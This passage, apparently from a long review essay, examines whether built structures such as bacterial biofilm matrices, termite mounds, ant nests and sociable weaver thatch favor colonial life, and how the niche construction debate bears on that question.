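Yan and colleagues then mixed the strains in equal numbers and left them for two days. On 1.5% agar, the non-builders overgrew the builders and confined them to the center of the colony, where nutrients run out. The builders' share fell from about 50% to 25%. On the softer 0.6% agar, their share rose to about 71%, as the swelling matrix pushed the non-builders into a thin band at the edge. The non-builders occupied the edge in both cases, but on the softer agar the builders had already covered most of the area.

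The strains were the same on every plate, so which one selection favored depended on the firmness of the agar. On firm agar, the osmotic difference that the matrix uses was small, and the matrix hindered the colony. Even when the strains grew separately, the builders' colonies were smaller than the non-builders' on firm agar and larger on soft agar, with the change occurring between 0.8% and 1.0% agar. Building the matrix is therefore a disadvantage on firm agar, as building is in clean surroundings in the toxin model.

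Ordinary cells might secrete less when secretion doesn't benefit them, but the builders in this experiment could not. Because the strains started in equal numbers, the experiment also didn't test whether a few builders could spread among many free-riders. Natural surfaces may also differ from laboratory ones. *Predator–prey dynamics of Vibrio cholerae on chitin suggest an alternative mode* compares how *V. cholerae* biofilms fare against a predatory bacterium. Biofilms on chitin, a natural food, behave in key respects like those on glass that lack RbmA or the polysaccharide. If the matrix plays a smaller role on chitin, experiments on other surfaces could overstate its importance in the sea.

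### A model with a refuge for builders

In *Cooperative environmental engineering via biofilm formation can stabilize consumer-resource systems*, Lynn, De Leenheer and Dalziel (2025) ask what a biofilm does for a whole population over a longer time. They model a chemostat, a vessel into which fresh nutrients flow steadily while liquid and floating cells flow out. Cooperators secrete an enzyme that makes the nutrients usable and can stick to the wall to form a biofilm, while free-riders do neither. Lynn and colleagues tie the two abilities together because bacteria often control both through quorum sensing, a form of chemical signaling that switches genes on when cells are crowded, so a mutation that disables the signaling can remove both.

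A free-rider grows at a rate of F/γ, where γ is a constant for converting nutrients into new cells and

F = μSE/(K + S)

Here S is the concentration of nutrients, E is the concentration of enzyme around the cell, μ sets the maximum growth rate, and K sets how quickly growth levels off as nutrients increase. A cooperator spends a fraction Q of its energy on the enzyme and the biofilm, so it grows at only (1 − Q)F/γ. In the liquid, where both types are exposed to the same enzyme concentration, the free-rider always grows faster. A cooperator on the wall can grow as fast as that free-rider only if the enzyme concentration there is 1/(1 − Q) times as high. At Q = 0.47, the median among runs in which all the types survived, the factor is about 1.9.

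Without a biofilm, free-riders brought down the whole population in all 500,000 simulations. To measure what the biofilm changes, Lynn and colleagues first had to rule out populations that would have died anyway, for instance because the cells grew too slowly to replace those that the outflow removed. They narrowed the ranges of the parameters until 100,000 randomly chosen settings all kept cooperators alive, both in the liquid and on the wall, with no free-riders present. Then they added free-riders to the same 100,000 settings:

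| Outcome after adding free-riders | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Cooperators in the liquid, cooperators on the wall and free-riders all persist | 74.2% |
| Free-riders disappear, cooperators persist | 13.1% |
| Everything collapses | 0.056% |
| Other outcomes, such as a biofilm that survives while the liquid is flushed clean | about 12.6% |

The 56 collapses occurred when the biofilm stayed too small, because few cells stuck to the wall, many fell off, or free-riders were plentiful at the start. The biofilm usually saved the cooperators, but in the most common outcome the free-riders also survived, with each type making up at least 5% of the population. The percentages don't measure how often real biofilms resist free-riders, because the settings were chosen for being safe without free-riders.

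A more serious limitation of the model is that free-riders can't enter the biofilm. The model assumes that enzyme there is shared more among cooperators. Cells on the wall also escape the outflow, which would benefit any cell able to stick. Lynn and colleagues acknowledge that free-riders can invade real biofilms, but argue that patches made up only of cooperators would be denser and keep more of the enzyme, much as the wall does in the model. The model also leaves out a mutant that makes matrix but no enzyme, which could live on the wall at its neighbors' expense. Drescher and colleagues tested this kind of mutant in thick biofilms and found that it lost.

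Lynn and colleagues call their subject environmental engineering rather than niche construction because they don't directly explore selection pressures or the adaptations that might follow. The types in the model compete, so their proportions change, but their traits stay fixed, and no cell can evolve to secrete more matrix or stick more firmly. The model can show that a biofilm would protect cooperators that already make one, but not whether selection would produce or improve the biofilm.

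### Matrices that free-riders exploit

Free-riders can also destroy the biofilm they live in. Otto and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in which a mutant that had stopped making matrix evolved inside a biofilm, exploited it, and caused it to collapse. Popat, Crusz and colleagues studied the related species *P. aeruginosa* in *Quorum-sensing and cheating in bacterial biofilms* (2012). They found that mutants that didn't take part in quorum sensing exploited the products of cells that did. Biofilms containing these mutants were thinner, less dense and more vulnerable to antibiotics. The mutants also reduced population growth more in biofilms than among free-floating cells.

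Different parts of one matrix can differ in how easily free-riders exploit them. Otto and colleagues mixed normal *B. subtilis* with mutants that lacked one or both of the matrix's main components. Mutants without the polysaccharide did as well as normal cells in the floating film and better in the liquid underneath, but mutants without the protein TasA lost to normal cells in the film. Whether *B. subtilis* looks open to free-riding therefore depends on which component is tested.

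A cell that fails to make one matrix component may still contribute the other. *Division of Labor during Biofilm Matrix Production* describes a mixture of two *B. subtilis* mutants, one that makes only polysaccharides and one that makes only TasA. Each mutant does better when it is rare. The mixture settles at 30% TasA producers, the proportion at which the group is most productive. This is closer to a division of roles than any of the competitions between builders and free-riders, although the researchers created the two specialists.

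In some models, free-riders even help cooperators survive. Babajanyan, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation*, simulate groups that split when full. At each step, the chance that some group dies is the same however many groups there are, so each group is safer when there are more. Free-riders multiply faster, which increases the number of groups and can keep a small population of cooperators from dying out. The benefit disappears when a group's chance of survival no longer depends on how cooperative the other groups are. A simulated biofilm gave a similar result, because as it grows, a smaller proportion of its cells are exposed at the edge.

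### Is making matrix cooperation at all?

Matrix production can also be a way of competing for space. *Impact of spatial distribution on the development of mutualism in microbes* describes simulations in which producers beat non-producers only when nutrients or oxygen are unevenly distributed. Producers grow more slowly at first, but the matrix later helps them push their descendants outward toward better conditions, much as a tree spends energy on a tall trunk and shades its neighbors. When nutrients and oxygen are the same everywhere, position gives no advantage, and the faster-growing non-producers win.

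The soft-agar result fits both readings. Builders shared the water and nutrients that their matrix drew in, and they also pushed the non-builders aside. If most of the advantage comes from pushing, free-riding is less of a problem, since a cell that stops secreting matrix loses its place. That would help explain why bacteria keep making matrix, but it would weaken the case that the matrix favors cooperation, because a lineage can crowd out its neighbors without its cells doing much for each other.

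### What happens to an abandoned matrix?

A living biofilm maintains its own matrix. Reichhardt, Matwichuk and colleagues report in *Non-disruptive matrix turnover is a conserved feature of biofilm aggregate growth* (2025) that the matrix turns over as clumps of cells grow, without breaking the clumps apart. But cells eventually leave, and the old matrix might then serve later settlers, as an old termite mound does.

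Part of the matrix remains after cells leave a biofilm. *Assembly and Development of the Pseudomonas aeruginosa Biofilm Matrix* reports that *P. aeruginosa* cells swim out from the center of a colony and leave a hole surrounded by intact matrix. Other cells can stay behind in the wall around the hole. A recent review, *The architecture and behavioral phenotype of microbial cells housed in citadel-like biofilms*, argues that the remodeled structure helps the biofilm persist and be recolonized.

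The cells that left are unlikely to be the ones that recolonize the shell. In the simulations of *A Mathematical Model of Quorum Sensing Induced Biofilm Detachment*, very few dispersed cells reattached to the biofilm they came from. The barrier around a living *V. cholerae* biofilm also keeps out returning relatives as well as unrelated cells. Cells that stay in the wall and multiply would leave the shell to their own descendants, but newcomers could be any bacteria that drift past, including free-riders. The Bap1 film illustrates this risk, since it helps nearby cells settle whether or not they have contributed.

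Cells that leave a biofilm may carry some of the benefit with them. Singh, in *Fragmented but functional*, found that cells from an old biofilm regrow quickly and can establish a new one faster than cells that have only lived free, and calls this a developmental "memory" of the first biofilm. In *V. cholerae*, aging cells make less polysaccharide, an enzyme trims what remains on their surface, and the matrix begins to repel them. They leave in clumps, which may keep relatives together when they settle elsewhere. This memory reaches the builders' descendants more reliably than an abandoned shell would, but it isn't ecological inheritance because it passes through the cells.

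The bacteria provide good evidence for the first link in the feedback loop, since the cells jointly change their surroundings, and for the second, as long as living cells maintain the matrix. The third link has partial support. Builders beat non-builders on soft agar, and matrix overproducers spread on chitin, but free-riders can win elsewhere. These contests are also mostly between types of cell inside a shared biofilm, not between organized groups and loose groups or loners. The fourth link remains untested here. Matrix genes pass from mother to daughter, so winning lineages should keep building, but the competition experiments lasted only days and did not follow the winners through repeated rounds of leaving, settling and building again.

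## Do nests and mounds favor life in colonies?

In insects, too, researchers seldom compare organized groups directly with solitary individuals. They have better evidence that a nest helps the colony inside it and that its layout changes how its occupants behave. But a nest could do both without giving colonies an advantage over solitary insects.

### Building without a plan

A termite worker is only about a centimeter long, so it is unlikely to have an overall view of the mound it works on. The French biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé proposed in 1959 that builders coordinate through the structure itself, a process he called stigmergy. Perna and Theraulaz, in *When social behaviour is moulded in clay*, describe how a worker that comes across a stimulus, such as a small heap of soil, adds a pellet to it. The pellet changes the heap's shape or smell, and this new stimulus prompts the next worker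 that passes. The workers don't have to meet or know what the finished nest looks like.

Black garden ants (*Lasius niger*) respond to at least two cues when they build. The first is a pheromone they add to their building material. Workers add more pellets where they find fresh ones, and the heaps grow into pillars. The second cue is height. When a pillar is about as tall as an ant is long, the ants start placing pellets on its sides instead of its top. This forms caps, which spread and merge into a roof.

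*Stigmergic construction and topochemical information shape ant nest architecture* combines observations of these ants with a computer model of their building. In the model, the form of the nest depends heavily on how long the pheromone lasts. The ants build many evenly spaced pillars and walls if it evaporates slowly, but a few pillars under a large roof if it evaporates quickly. Hot or dry conditions speed up evaporation, so the ants build larger shelters when they are most likely to dry out, without any ant changing the rules it follows. According to *Modern termites inherited the potential of collective construction from their common ancestor*, changing only the evaporation rate lets the model reproduce the nests of three *Lasius* species.

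Many simulations assume that termites use a similar "cement pheromone", but the experimental evidence for it is weak. Facchini, Rathery and colleagues (2024), in *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites*, tested whether termites could build without one. They gave groups of *Coptotermes gestroi* (50 workers and 5 soldiers) a disk of damp clay with two pillars in the middle, each 6 mm high. The researchers scattered loose pellets around the pillars, having heated them to remove any chemical marks. The termites picked up pellets from all over the disk, but dropped them mainly on the tips of the pillars and along the edge of the disk.

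The tips of the pillars were both the highest and the most sharply curved places on the disk. To separate height from curvature, Facchini and colleagues replaced the pillars with a wall of even height that curved most sharply at its two ends. In 7 of 11 trials, the termites concentrated their pellets at the ends, which suggests they were responding to curvature rather than height. But they also placed pellets along the edge of the disk, even though it was almost flat for a termite walking across it.

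Evaporation can explain why the termites dropped pellets in both places. Water evaporates quickly where damp clay meets dry plastic, and also from curved tips. In still air, the evaporation from each square millimeter of a damp ball's surface is inversely proportional to the ball's radius, so halving the radius doubles the evaporation. To see where water was escaping, the team set up the same disks without termites and wetted the clay with a salt solution. Salt built up where the termites had dropped most of their pellets.

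A pellet dropped on a tip makes the surface rougher, which concentrates evaporation there and attracts more pellets. This is stigmergy without a special pheromone, at least in the early stage of building that the experiment covered. Facchini and colleagues don't rule out pheromones in later stages. They note that fresh pellets are damp, so in a natural nest the effect of their moisture would be hard to distinguish from that of a pheromone.

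The experiment may also explain why earlier studies disagreed. *Surface curvature guides early construction activity in mound-building termites* (2018) linked activity to hollows, where the surface curves inward. Green, Bardunias and colleagues (2017), in *Excavation and aggregation as organizing factors in de novo construction*, concluded that digging and crowding organize early building more than stigmergic deposition does. Termites usually dig and build side by side, which makes the cues for each hard to separate. Facchini and colleagues avoided this problem by supplying loose pellets, and they suspect that the 2018 study measured digging.

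Colonies can also match the size of their nest to their population by following simple rules. In an experiment that Perna and Theraulaz describe, black garden ants dug more slowly as their nest approached its final volume. When the researchers added more ants, digging resumed until the nest was large enough for them too. An ant can respond to how crowded its surroundings are, so it doesn't need to know the size of the colony or the volume of the nest.

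### How a mound exchanges gas

A large colony uses up oxygen and produces carbon dioxide underground. In *Termite mounds harness diurnal temperature oscillations for ventilation*, King, Ocko and Mahadevan (2017) studied how the carbon dioxide gets out of mounds of *Odontotermes obesus*, a fungus-growing termite common in southern Asia. The mounds stand 1 to 2 meters above the nest. Each has a wide central chimney and thin outer ridges, called flutes, that contain air channels. The chimney and the channels connect at the top and in the nest.

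The mound's walls have no visible holes, but air makes up 37–47% of their volume. Their pores are only about 5 thousandths of a millimeter wide, so carbon dioxide can diffuse through the walls but wind can't blow through them. Diffusion takes about four days to carry the gas 2 meters, which is too slow to bring it up from the nest, so something has to move the air inside the mound.

King and colleagues measured the airflow in 78 flutes of 25 mounds near Bangalore. They had to finish each measurement within about five minutes, because termites attack foreign objects and plaster them with building material. During the day, the thin flutes warm up faster than the thick center, so air rises in the flutes and sinks in the central chimney. At night, the flutes cool first and the circulation reverses.

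The night flow is much stronger. By day, carbon dioxide in the nest climbed to nearly 6%, while the air in the chimney 1.5 meters above contained a fraction of 1%. After the flow reversed in the evening, air from the nest rose through the chimney and mixed through the mound, and the carbon dioxide gradually escaped through the walls. Concentrations stayed fairly low everywhere until morning.

According to an earlier theory, heat from the termites and their fungus drives the circulation. King and colleagues tested this in an intact, abandoned mound. The air in it followed the same daily cycle, so the mound doesn't need a colony's heat to circulate air. But the flow at night was much weaker than in occupied mounds, so a living colony may still contribute. King and colleagues also pointed a powerful fan at an occupied mound and detected no effect on the flow inside.

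A termite colony's heat raises the temperature of its mound. According to the review *Termite mound architecture and climate control*, inhabited mounds are 1.4–6.1 °C warmer than uninhabited ones. Temperatures in the nest vary by at most 4 °C over a day, even when the outside air temperature varies by up to 20 °C.

Other mounds have large openings, so the closed circulation that King and colleagues found can't be universal. *Termite mound architecture regulates nest temperature and correlates with species identities* reports that in one African savanna, open mounds of *Macrotermes subhyalinus* stayed cooler than nearby closed mounds of a related species. *Revisiting stigmergy in light of multi-functional, biogenic, termite structures as communication channel* notes that the same species, *Macrotermes bellicosus*, builds closed mounds in part of West Africa and mounds with openings near the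 base in Uganda.

Ventilation looks useful to a colony, although King and colleagues measured air, not survival. It may favor large colonies in particular, because the carbon dioxide comes from the crowd of termites and their fungus. A lone termite would have little use for ventilation. A ventilated mound therefore removes a problem that only colonies have, which should increase their advantage over loners. The mound's protection against drying out, however, could help a lone termite as much as a member of a colony. None of these studies measured how either effect changes the number of descendants.

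### After the builders die

The abandoned mound near Bangalore suggests that a new colony can inherit ventilation that still works. This makes an old mound more valuable than its soil, and may help explain the long reuse of the *Macrotermes falciger* mound. *Climate control in termite mounds* (2024) cites a study of an even older spatial pattern of mounds, about 4,000 years old, though the age of a pattern doesn't show how long colonies lived in any one mound.

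A mound's next occupants may belong to another species, so selection is unlikely to favor building mounds to last for their benefit. The builders' own needs can explain the upkeep, since an intact wall protects the colony living there now. King and colleagues identified the abandoned mound as dead because the holes they cut for their sensors stayed open.

Not every colony inherits a nest. Florida harvester ant colonies move at least once or twice a year and dig a new nest each time. Perna and Theraulaz cite an estimate that about 5,000 workers, weighing 15 to 20 grams in total, dig out some 20 kilograms of sand in four or five days.

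### How layout changes contact among members

An ant nest also affects which ants meet. In *Modular nest structure influences activity cycle synchronisation in ant colonies*, Richardson, Rüegg and colleagues (2026) housed 13 colonies of the acorn ant *Leptothorax acervorum* in two kinds of artificial nest. One had a single large chamber, and the other had the same total area divided into an inner and an outer chamber linked by a passage. Each colony spent six days in each kind of nest, and about half the colonies started in each. Cameras tracked the ants using barcodes attached to them.

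In nests with two chambers, the nurses that tend the brood spent less time in contact with foragers, and each group had more contact with its own members. More workers were clearly either nurses or foragers, and the two groups shared less of the nest. Workers that belonged to neither group spent more time with foragers and moved faster, which helped spread activity between the chambers. Even so, the colony's regular bursts of activity, about 20 minutes apart, became less pronounced.

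The layout therefore strengthened the division of roles in the same ants within days, without selection. So if a colony in an elaborate nest is highly organized, the nest may have produced that organization directly, without having favored organized colonies over others. The researchers built the nests, so the experiment doesn't show that ants make such nests themselves.

Ants change how they dig when disease threatens. In *Architectural immunity* (2025), Leckie, Andon and colleagues exposed groups of black garden ants to a fungus that kills ants and covers their corpses in infectious spores. NPR's *Some ant architects design a colony to cut the risk of disease* (2025) identifies the fungus as *Metarhizium brunneum*. Science News' *Ants changed the architecture of their nests when exposed to a pathogen*, which covered an earlier version of the work, reports that 20 groups of 180 workers dug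 in jars of soil for a day before the researchers added 20 more ants to each jar. In half of the jars, the newcomers carried the fungus. The team scanned the growing nests with X-rays over the next six days.

The groups with the fungus dug faster. After six days, their nest entrances were 0.62 cm farther apart on average. Their chambers, which in a full colony would hold the queen, the brood and food, were less central and had fewer direct connections between them. When Leckie and colleagues simulated an outbreak in each nest, fewer ants received high doses of the fungus in the nests that exposed groups had dug.

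The benefit of the altered layout depended largely on the ants' behavior. Infected ants spend more time near the surface, away from the rest. Popular Science's *Ants ‘social distance’ during a pandemic* reports that in the simulations, the layout had only a small effect by itself but made this self-isolation more effective. The longer routes also made the nests less efficient.

The scans show that exposed groups dig differently, but the evidence that this reduces disease comes from simulations, not from counts of surviving ants. A separate experiment makes the simulations more believable. In a doctoral thesis, *The interplay of social structure, spatial structure and disease transmission*, Leckie (2025) altered the nest networks of colonies while tracking the ants, and found that the ants' contact networks took on the density and divisions of the nest.

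Like ventilation, protection against epidemics matters more to a large group than to a solitary animal. A nest that slows the spread of disease could make living in a large colony less dangerous. But the experiment compared exposed groups with unexposed groups, so it doesn't show whether a colony in such a nest would reproduce more than ants living in smaller numbers.

Nest layout can also affect work outside the nest. Desert harvester ants lose water while foraging and recover it from the seeds they bring home. Gordon (2025), in *Nest Entrance Architecture and the Regulation of Foraging Activity*, describes a chamber just inside the entrance where foragers meet other ants, and these encounters influence whether the foragers go out again. The surrounding chambers connect only through this one. Gordon mapped nests in the field without rearranging them, so this is weaker evidence of cause than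 the experiments with tracked ants.

### Why offspring might stay

Perna and Theraulaz point out that nest building and advanced sociality often occur together in unrelated animals. They suggest this is because a nest takes a lot of effort to build but benefits everyone living in it. The defended-nest account of insect societies also explains why the young would stay. A safe nest with food inside or nearby is hard to replace and worth defending. Young that leave will probably die before they establish their own. Staying is safer, and the young may inherit the nest and can help defend and feed their siblings.

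Whether an animal passes on more of its genes by staying to help than by leaving depends on its chances of success outside the nest and on how closely it is related to those it helps. In an invented example, a young termite that founds its own nest raises 20 offspring, while one that stays enables its parents to raise three more young. The table multiplies each number by relatedness, which is 0.5 for offspring and full siblings and 0.25 for half siblings.

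| Chance of founding a nest | The extra young are | Value of leaving | Value of staying | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full siblings | 1.0 | 1.5 | Staying |
| 10% | Half siblings | 1.0 | 0.75 | Leaving |
| 20% | Full siblings | 2.0 | 1.5 | Leaving |

A better nest can favor life in colonies by increasing the number of extra young that a helper makes possible, unless it adds just as many for an animal that nests alone.

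Most of the comparative evidence for the account comes from animals that live inside their food. *A new narrative for social immunity research in termites* describes termites that live and feed within a single piece of wood, and biologists generally think that the first termites lived this way. Soldiers also evolved in aphids and thrips that live in plant galls, and some shrimps that live in sponges have colonies with a single breeding female. These lineages are only distantly related, yet they all live in food-rich homes that a few defenders can protect.

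But the animals found the log or sponge they live in, even if termites hollow out their log and use it up by eating it. These cases support the idea that a fortress favors staying, but they are weaker evidence that building one does. Termites already lived in colonies before some of them built great mounds, so the mounds can't explain how termite colonies began. They might still help explain why some colonies became so large.

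Paper wasps come closer to showing that building favors life in colonies. According to *Niche construction in ecology*, which cites the biologist Mike Hansell, improvements in how these wasps make paper apparently had large effects on their colony size and social complexity. Colony size could also affect building, because large colonies have more workers. Perna and Theraulaz note that the most populous insect colonies build the most complex nests, partly because a bigger nest has more varied temperatures, humidity and other cues for builders to respond to.

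Some structures would be of little use without an organized group. In the nests of *Cubitermes* termites, few corridors connect the chambers, and soldiers have large, hard heads that fit the corridors exactly. When ants attack, soldiers can isolate part of the nest by blocking one or a few corridors. Perna and Theraulaz report this as a likely advantage of having so few connections. If so, the layout helps a colony with soldiers far more than it would help a lone termite or a group without defenders.

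Other biologists emphasize relatedness. If a mother mates with only one male, her young are on average as closely related to their siblings as to their own offspring, so natural selection can favor helping at home even if the advantage is small. In 2008 William Hughes and colleagues reconstructed the mating habits of bees, wasps and ants from 267 living species. In all eight lineages that independently evolved societies, the ancestral females mated with a single male.

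Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson argued in 2010 that a defensible nest came first and that high relatedness resulted from staying together. More than a hundred biologists signed a reply defending the importance of relatedness. The two sides disagree about which factor to emphasize, but the table suggests why it is hard to leave either out. The nest affects how much a helper can achieve and what it gives up, while relatedness determines how much that help is worth to the helper.

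Neither a nest nor close kinship is enough to produce a colony. Most bee species are solitary, even though their females build nests and many of them mate only once. The effects of the two factors are also hard to separate by comparing living species, because the lineages that became social tended to have both. A more direct test would give the same kind of nest to single females and to groups, leave others without one, and count the descendants of each.

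### Who maintains a communal nest?

Researchers can study relatedness alongside building in the sociable weaver, a small bird of southern Africa. Colonies of five to over 300 birds share the largest communal nest of any bird. Families have their own chambers, but a thick common thatch covers them all. The thatch shelters the birds from predators, supports the chambers and reduces temperature changes, especially in the deep chambers near the center. If too few birds maintain it, parts of the nest can collapse.

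van Dijk, Kaden and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperative investment in public goods is kin directed in communal nests*, observed 23 colonies and used DNA from 1,138 birds to estimate relatedness. Males in the same colony had an average relatedness of only 0.055, compared with 0.5 for full brothers. But males tend to stay where they hatched, and related males lived close to each other within the nest. Males did 89% of the thatch building, and about 61% of the building took place over the quarter of the chambers nearest to the builder's own.

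That pattern could arise from pure selfishness, since a bird that repairs the roof over its own chamber also shelters its neighbors. Van Dijk and colleagues have better evidence. Males that built thatch had closer male relatives in the nearest quarter of the chambers than males that did not build, even after accounting for age. A bird concerned only with its own roof would have no reason to build more when its neighbors are kin. Still, the finding is a correlation, and an earlier study of the wasp *Ropalidia marginata*, which van Dijk and colleagues cite, found no relationship between kinship and building.

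Aggression may also keep the birds building. Van Dijk and colleagues thought this unlikely because they saw only about 39% of adults add to the thatch and few fights during building. Two years later, Leighton and Vander Meiden (2016), in *Sociable Weavers Increase Cooperative Nest Construction after Suffering Aggression*, reported that thatch builders were the most aggressive birds. Birds that worked inside chambers, which may be a more selfish activity, suffered relatively more aggression. Birds also did more work on the thatch after suffering aggression. Kinship and aggression could both matter, with relatives more willing to build and builders pressuring those that hold back.

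Neither study compared colonies with pairs nesting alone, so they provide better evidence about who maintains the thatch than about whether it favors colonies. A good thatch may still help create the groups of related males that maintain it, if it is part of the reason sons stay home. Van Dijk and colleagues attribute the cooperation to whatever conditions favor staying, and mention the harsh climate and predators, but did not test whether sons leave more often when the thatch is poor.

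## Is niche construction a cause of evolution in its own right?

Biologists agree that organisms change their surroundings in ways that can alter selection, but disagree about whether this makes niche construction an evolutionary process in its own right, alongside natural selection. Critics think natural selection already explains everything that supporters credit to niche construction.

The best-known version of this view comes from the biologist Richard Dawkins. An organism's phenotype is its observable traits, such as a beaver's teeth. In 1982 Dawkins introduced the extended phenotype, which adds adaptations outside the body, such as a beaver's dam. Gene variants (alleles) that led beavers to build good dams spread because the dams helped those beavers leave more offspring. Alleles for strong teeth spread in the same way, so biologists can explain the dam just as they explain the teeth.

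This account also explains why builders tend to change their surroundings in ways that suit them, since alleles for building useless dams didn't last. If someone credits niche construction with the good match between beavers and ponds, Dawkins can reply that earlier selection produced the dam-building. This doesn't apply to by-products, because selection didn't shape them for their effects. Laland and Sterelny (2006), in *Seven Reasons (Not) to Neglect Niche Construction*, quote Dawkins calling it "little short of pernicious" to apply the term niche construction to by-products as well.

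### A new name for known processes?

*The Niche Construction Perspective*, a 2014 paper by Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, sets out both sides of the debate. Four skeptics wrote the first version alone and sent it for comments to Kevin Laland, a leading supporter of the theory, who then became a coauthor.

The skeptics define evolution as change in how common different DNA sequences are in a population. Standard theory recognizes four processes that cause this change. Mutation and migration supply variation, while natural selection and chance (genetic drift) sort it. The skeptics don't count niche construction as a fifth process because they see it as only one of the many things that can set these four going.

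Their main example is milk. Babies can digest lactose, the sugar in milk, but only some adults can. Dairy farming added milk to the adult diet, so alleles that let adults digest lactose became advantageous, and selection made them more common. A change in climate can also make an allele advantageous, but biologists don't count climate change as an evolutionary process.

The skeptics also see no reason to expect niche construction to improve the match between organisms and their surroundings. For example, parasites that compete for a host's resources may kill it sooner. Natural selection systematically tends to retain what increases fitness, but "any change an organism makes" has no such tendency.

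*Niche construction* (2017), a post on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog Why Evolution Is True, recommends another critique, by Manan Gupta and colleagues. They argue that biologists had studied these feedbacks for decades and that the theory's claims to novelty don't hold up.

Supporters concede part of this. Laland and Sterelny list eight bodies of existing theory that deal with such feedback, including models of coevolution, habitat selection and maternal effects. On their website *What's new about niche construction theory?*, supporters also accept that Lewontin's equations can mislead, because leaving O out of the second equation seems to imply that standard theory denies that organisms change their environment, which Lewontin did not intend. But supporters think biologists have underestimated the feedback because they have dealt with it piece by piece.

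### What the extended phenotype leaves out

A beaver dam affects selection on the alleles for building dams, and the concept of the extended phenotype covers this effect. But the dam also creates a pond, which changes selection on many other beaver traits. Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman (2005), in *On the Breadth and Significance of Niche Construction*, argue that for this second kind of feedback it doesn't matter whether dam-building is an adaptation.

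One example is a group of snails in the Negev desert that eat lichens growing inside limestone. The snails swallow rock along with the lichen and excrete it, breaking down about a metric ton of rock per hectare each year. Eating lichen is an adaptation with little ecological effect, but the soil the snails produce as a by-product affects the whole desert.

The supporters' second point is that built surroundings can outlast their builders. Laland and Sterelny describe two-gene models, which earthworms can illustrate. One gene affects how much a worm enriches the soil, and the other affects a trait that is useful only in rich soil. If selection turns against enriching the soil, the soil can keep improving for some generations because many worms still enrich it, so the second gene keeps spreading. Predicting this would require knowing the history of the soil as well as the present selection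 on the builders.

Supporters also explain the spread of milk digestion differently. There are no genes for dairy farming, so earlier selection on such genes can't explain why some peoples took it up. In a model by Marcus Feldman and Luca Cavalli-Sforza, the allele for digesting milk became common within the roughly 300 generations available only if milk users very reliably passed the custom on to their children.

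Some biologists once thought that the alleles that let adults digest milk had spread before dairy farming, but later work showed that dairy farming came first. Laland counts the correction as a success for research that took niche construction seriously. Skeptics can accept the corrected history and reply that standard theory explains it just as well. A successful prediction of something that standard theory could not explain would persuade them, but they doubt that supporters can produce one.

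### Two predictions

Laland, Odling-Smee and Endler (2017), in *Niche construction, sources of selection and trait coevolution*, offer ten predictions, starting from a comparison with breeding. A breeder selects for the same trait year after year, whereas wild environments fluctuate. When organisms regulate their surroundings, selection should fall between these two cases, so selection from built surroundings should vary less over time and from place to place than selection from unregulated ones. Selection should also be weaker where building has long protected organisms from changes in the environment. They also predict that new kinds of building will at first cause unusually strong selection, which will weaken as the population adapts.

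Clark, Deffner and colleagues (2020), in *Niche Construction Affects the Variability and Strength of Natural Selection*, tested the first prediction with published selection gradients from wild populations. Laland, Odling-Smee and Endler were among the coauthors. A selection gradient estimates how much relative fitness changes when a trait increases by one standard deviation, after allowing for other measured traits. If the gradient for body size is 0.2, for instance, an animal one standard deviation larger than average is expected to have about 20% higher fitness.

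Two of the researchers independently classified the source of selection behind each gradient without seeing the estimates, and they nearly always agreed. "Constructed" sources included habitats and foods that animals choose, as well as things they build. For variation between years, the team had 979 gradients after excluding borderline cases:

| Source of selection | Gradients | Studies |
|---|---|---|
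| Not constructed | 488 | 18 |
| Mixed | 443 | 11 |
| Constructed | 48 | 3 |

Because so few cases were purely constructed, the main analysis combined them with the mixed ones. Selection varied less from year to year in this combined group than in the other group, and the 99% credible intervals for the two groups did not overlap. The result held when Clark and colleagues counted only physical structures such as nests and burrows, and when they deliberately misclassified a random tenth of the data.

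The evidence for the rest of the prediction is weaker. Variation between places fit the prediction in the main analysis, but the pattern reversed among studies that measured both kinds of source. The samples were small, and Clark and colleagues give the spatial results less weight. Selection was also weaker on average in the combined group, though the estimates partly overlapped. The difference was clearer for purely constructed sources, but the pooled data included only five studies of these. Clark and colleagues call the analysis provisional, partly because they usually had to rely on the original researchers' judgment of what caused selection.

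The prediction about new kinds of building remains untested because only eight gradients in the database involved them. Clark and colleagues point to species that have changed quickly in cities, but traits can change without selection if individuals develop differently in new surroundings.

Even a clear success for the first prediction might not persuade the skeptics, because standard theory also predicts steadier selection in steadier surroundings, whether in a nest or a natural deep cave. The analysis does suggest that builders often make selection steadier, which could help biologists predict evolution. Whether that makes building a separate evolutionary process depends on how one defines a process.

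The untested prediction matters more for collectives because a feedback loop requires a structure to create or strengthen selection for organized groups, while the first prediction is largely about structures that reduce selection. One structure can reduce some selection pressures and create others. Laland, Odling-Smee and Endler note that a web helps a spider catch food but exposes it to birds, which can favor new defenses such as building dummy spiders. They also suggest that larger webs favored group living, which then favored less aggression. Biologists could test this by reconstructing the order in which these traits evolved across spider species. Clark and colleagues did not compare organized groups with loners.

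### Whose phenotype is a mound?

A termite mound is harder to assign to one individual's phenotype than a beaver's teeth are, because its many builders have different genomes. *What's new about niche construction theory?* gives termite mounds as an example of an extended phenotype, but later objects that extended phenotypes belong to individuals, not collections of individuals. It illustrates the objection with sediment that many species churn up as a by-product. A mound is also a collective product, but selection has probably shaped it for its effects.

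An extended phenotype can have several builders. Many genes affect the shape of a beaver's tooth, and genes in many workers can affect the shape of a mound. An allele might make workers repair walls slightly better. The workers may leave no offspring, but some of their brothers and sisters carry the same allele and fly off to found new colonies. If better walls help the colony produce more of these founders, the allele can spread. The mound is then a joint phenotype of the colony's members, though no single genome accounts for it. Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman also reject a sharp line between individual and collective building. Termite nests, beaver dams and the communal webs of some spiders all show signs of design, although groups build them.

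A mound occupied by a succession of colonies is harder to classify. If colonies occupied the 2,200-year-old mound continuously, for about 20 years each, it has housed more than a hundred. When a new colony moves in, its alleles have not yet affected the mound, so the mound is part of its environment. As its workers repair and extend the walls, more of the mound becomes their extended phenotype. Wells, in *The extended phenotype(s)*, contrasts niche construction theory, which places an artifact in its builder's environment, with the extended phenotype, which groups it with the builder's genes. In an old mound, the two descriptions can apply to different parts of the same wall.

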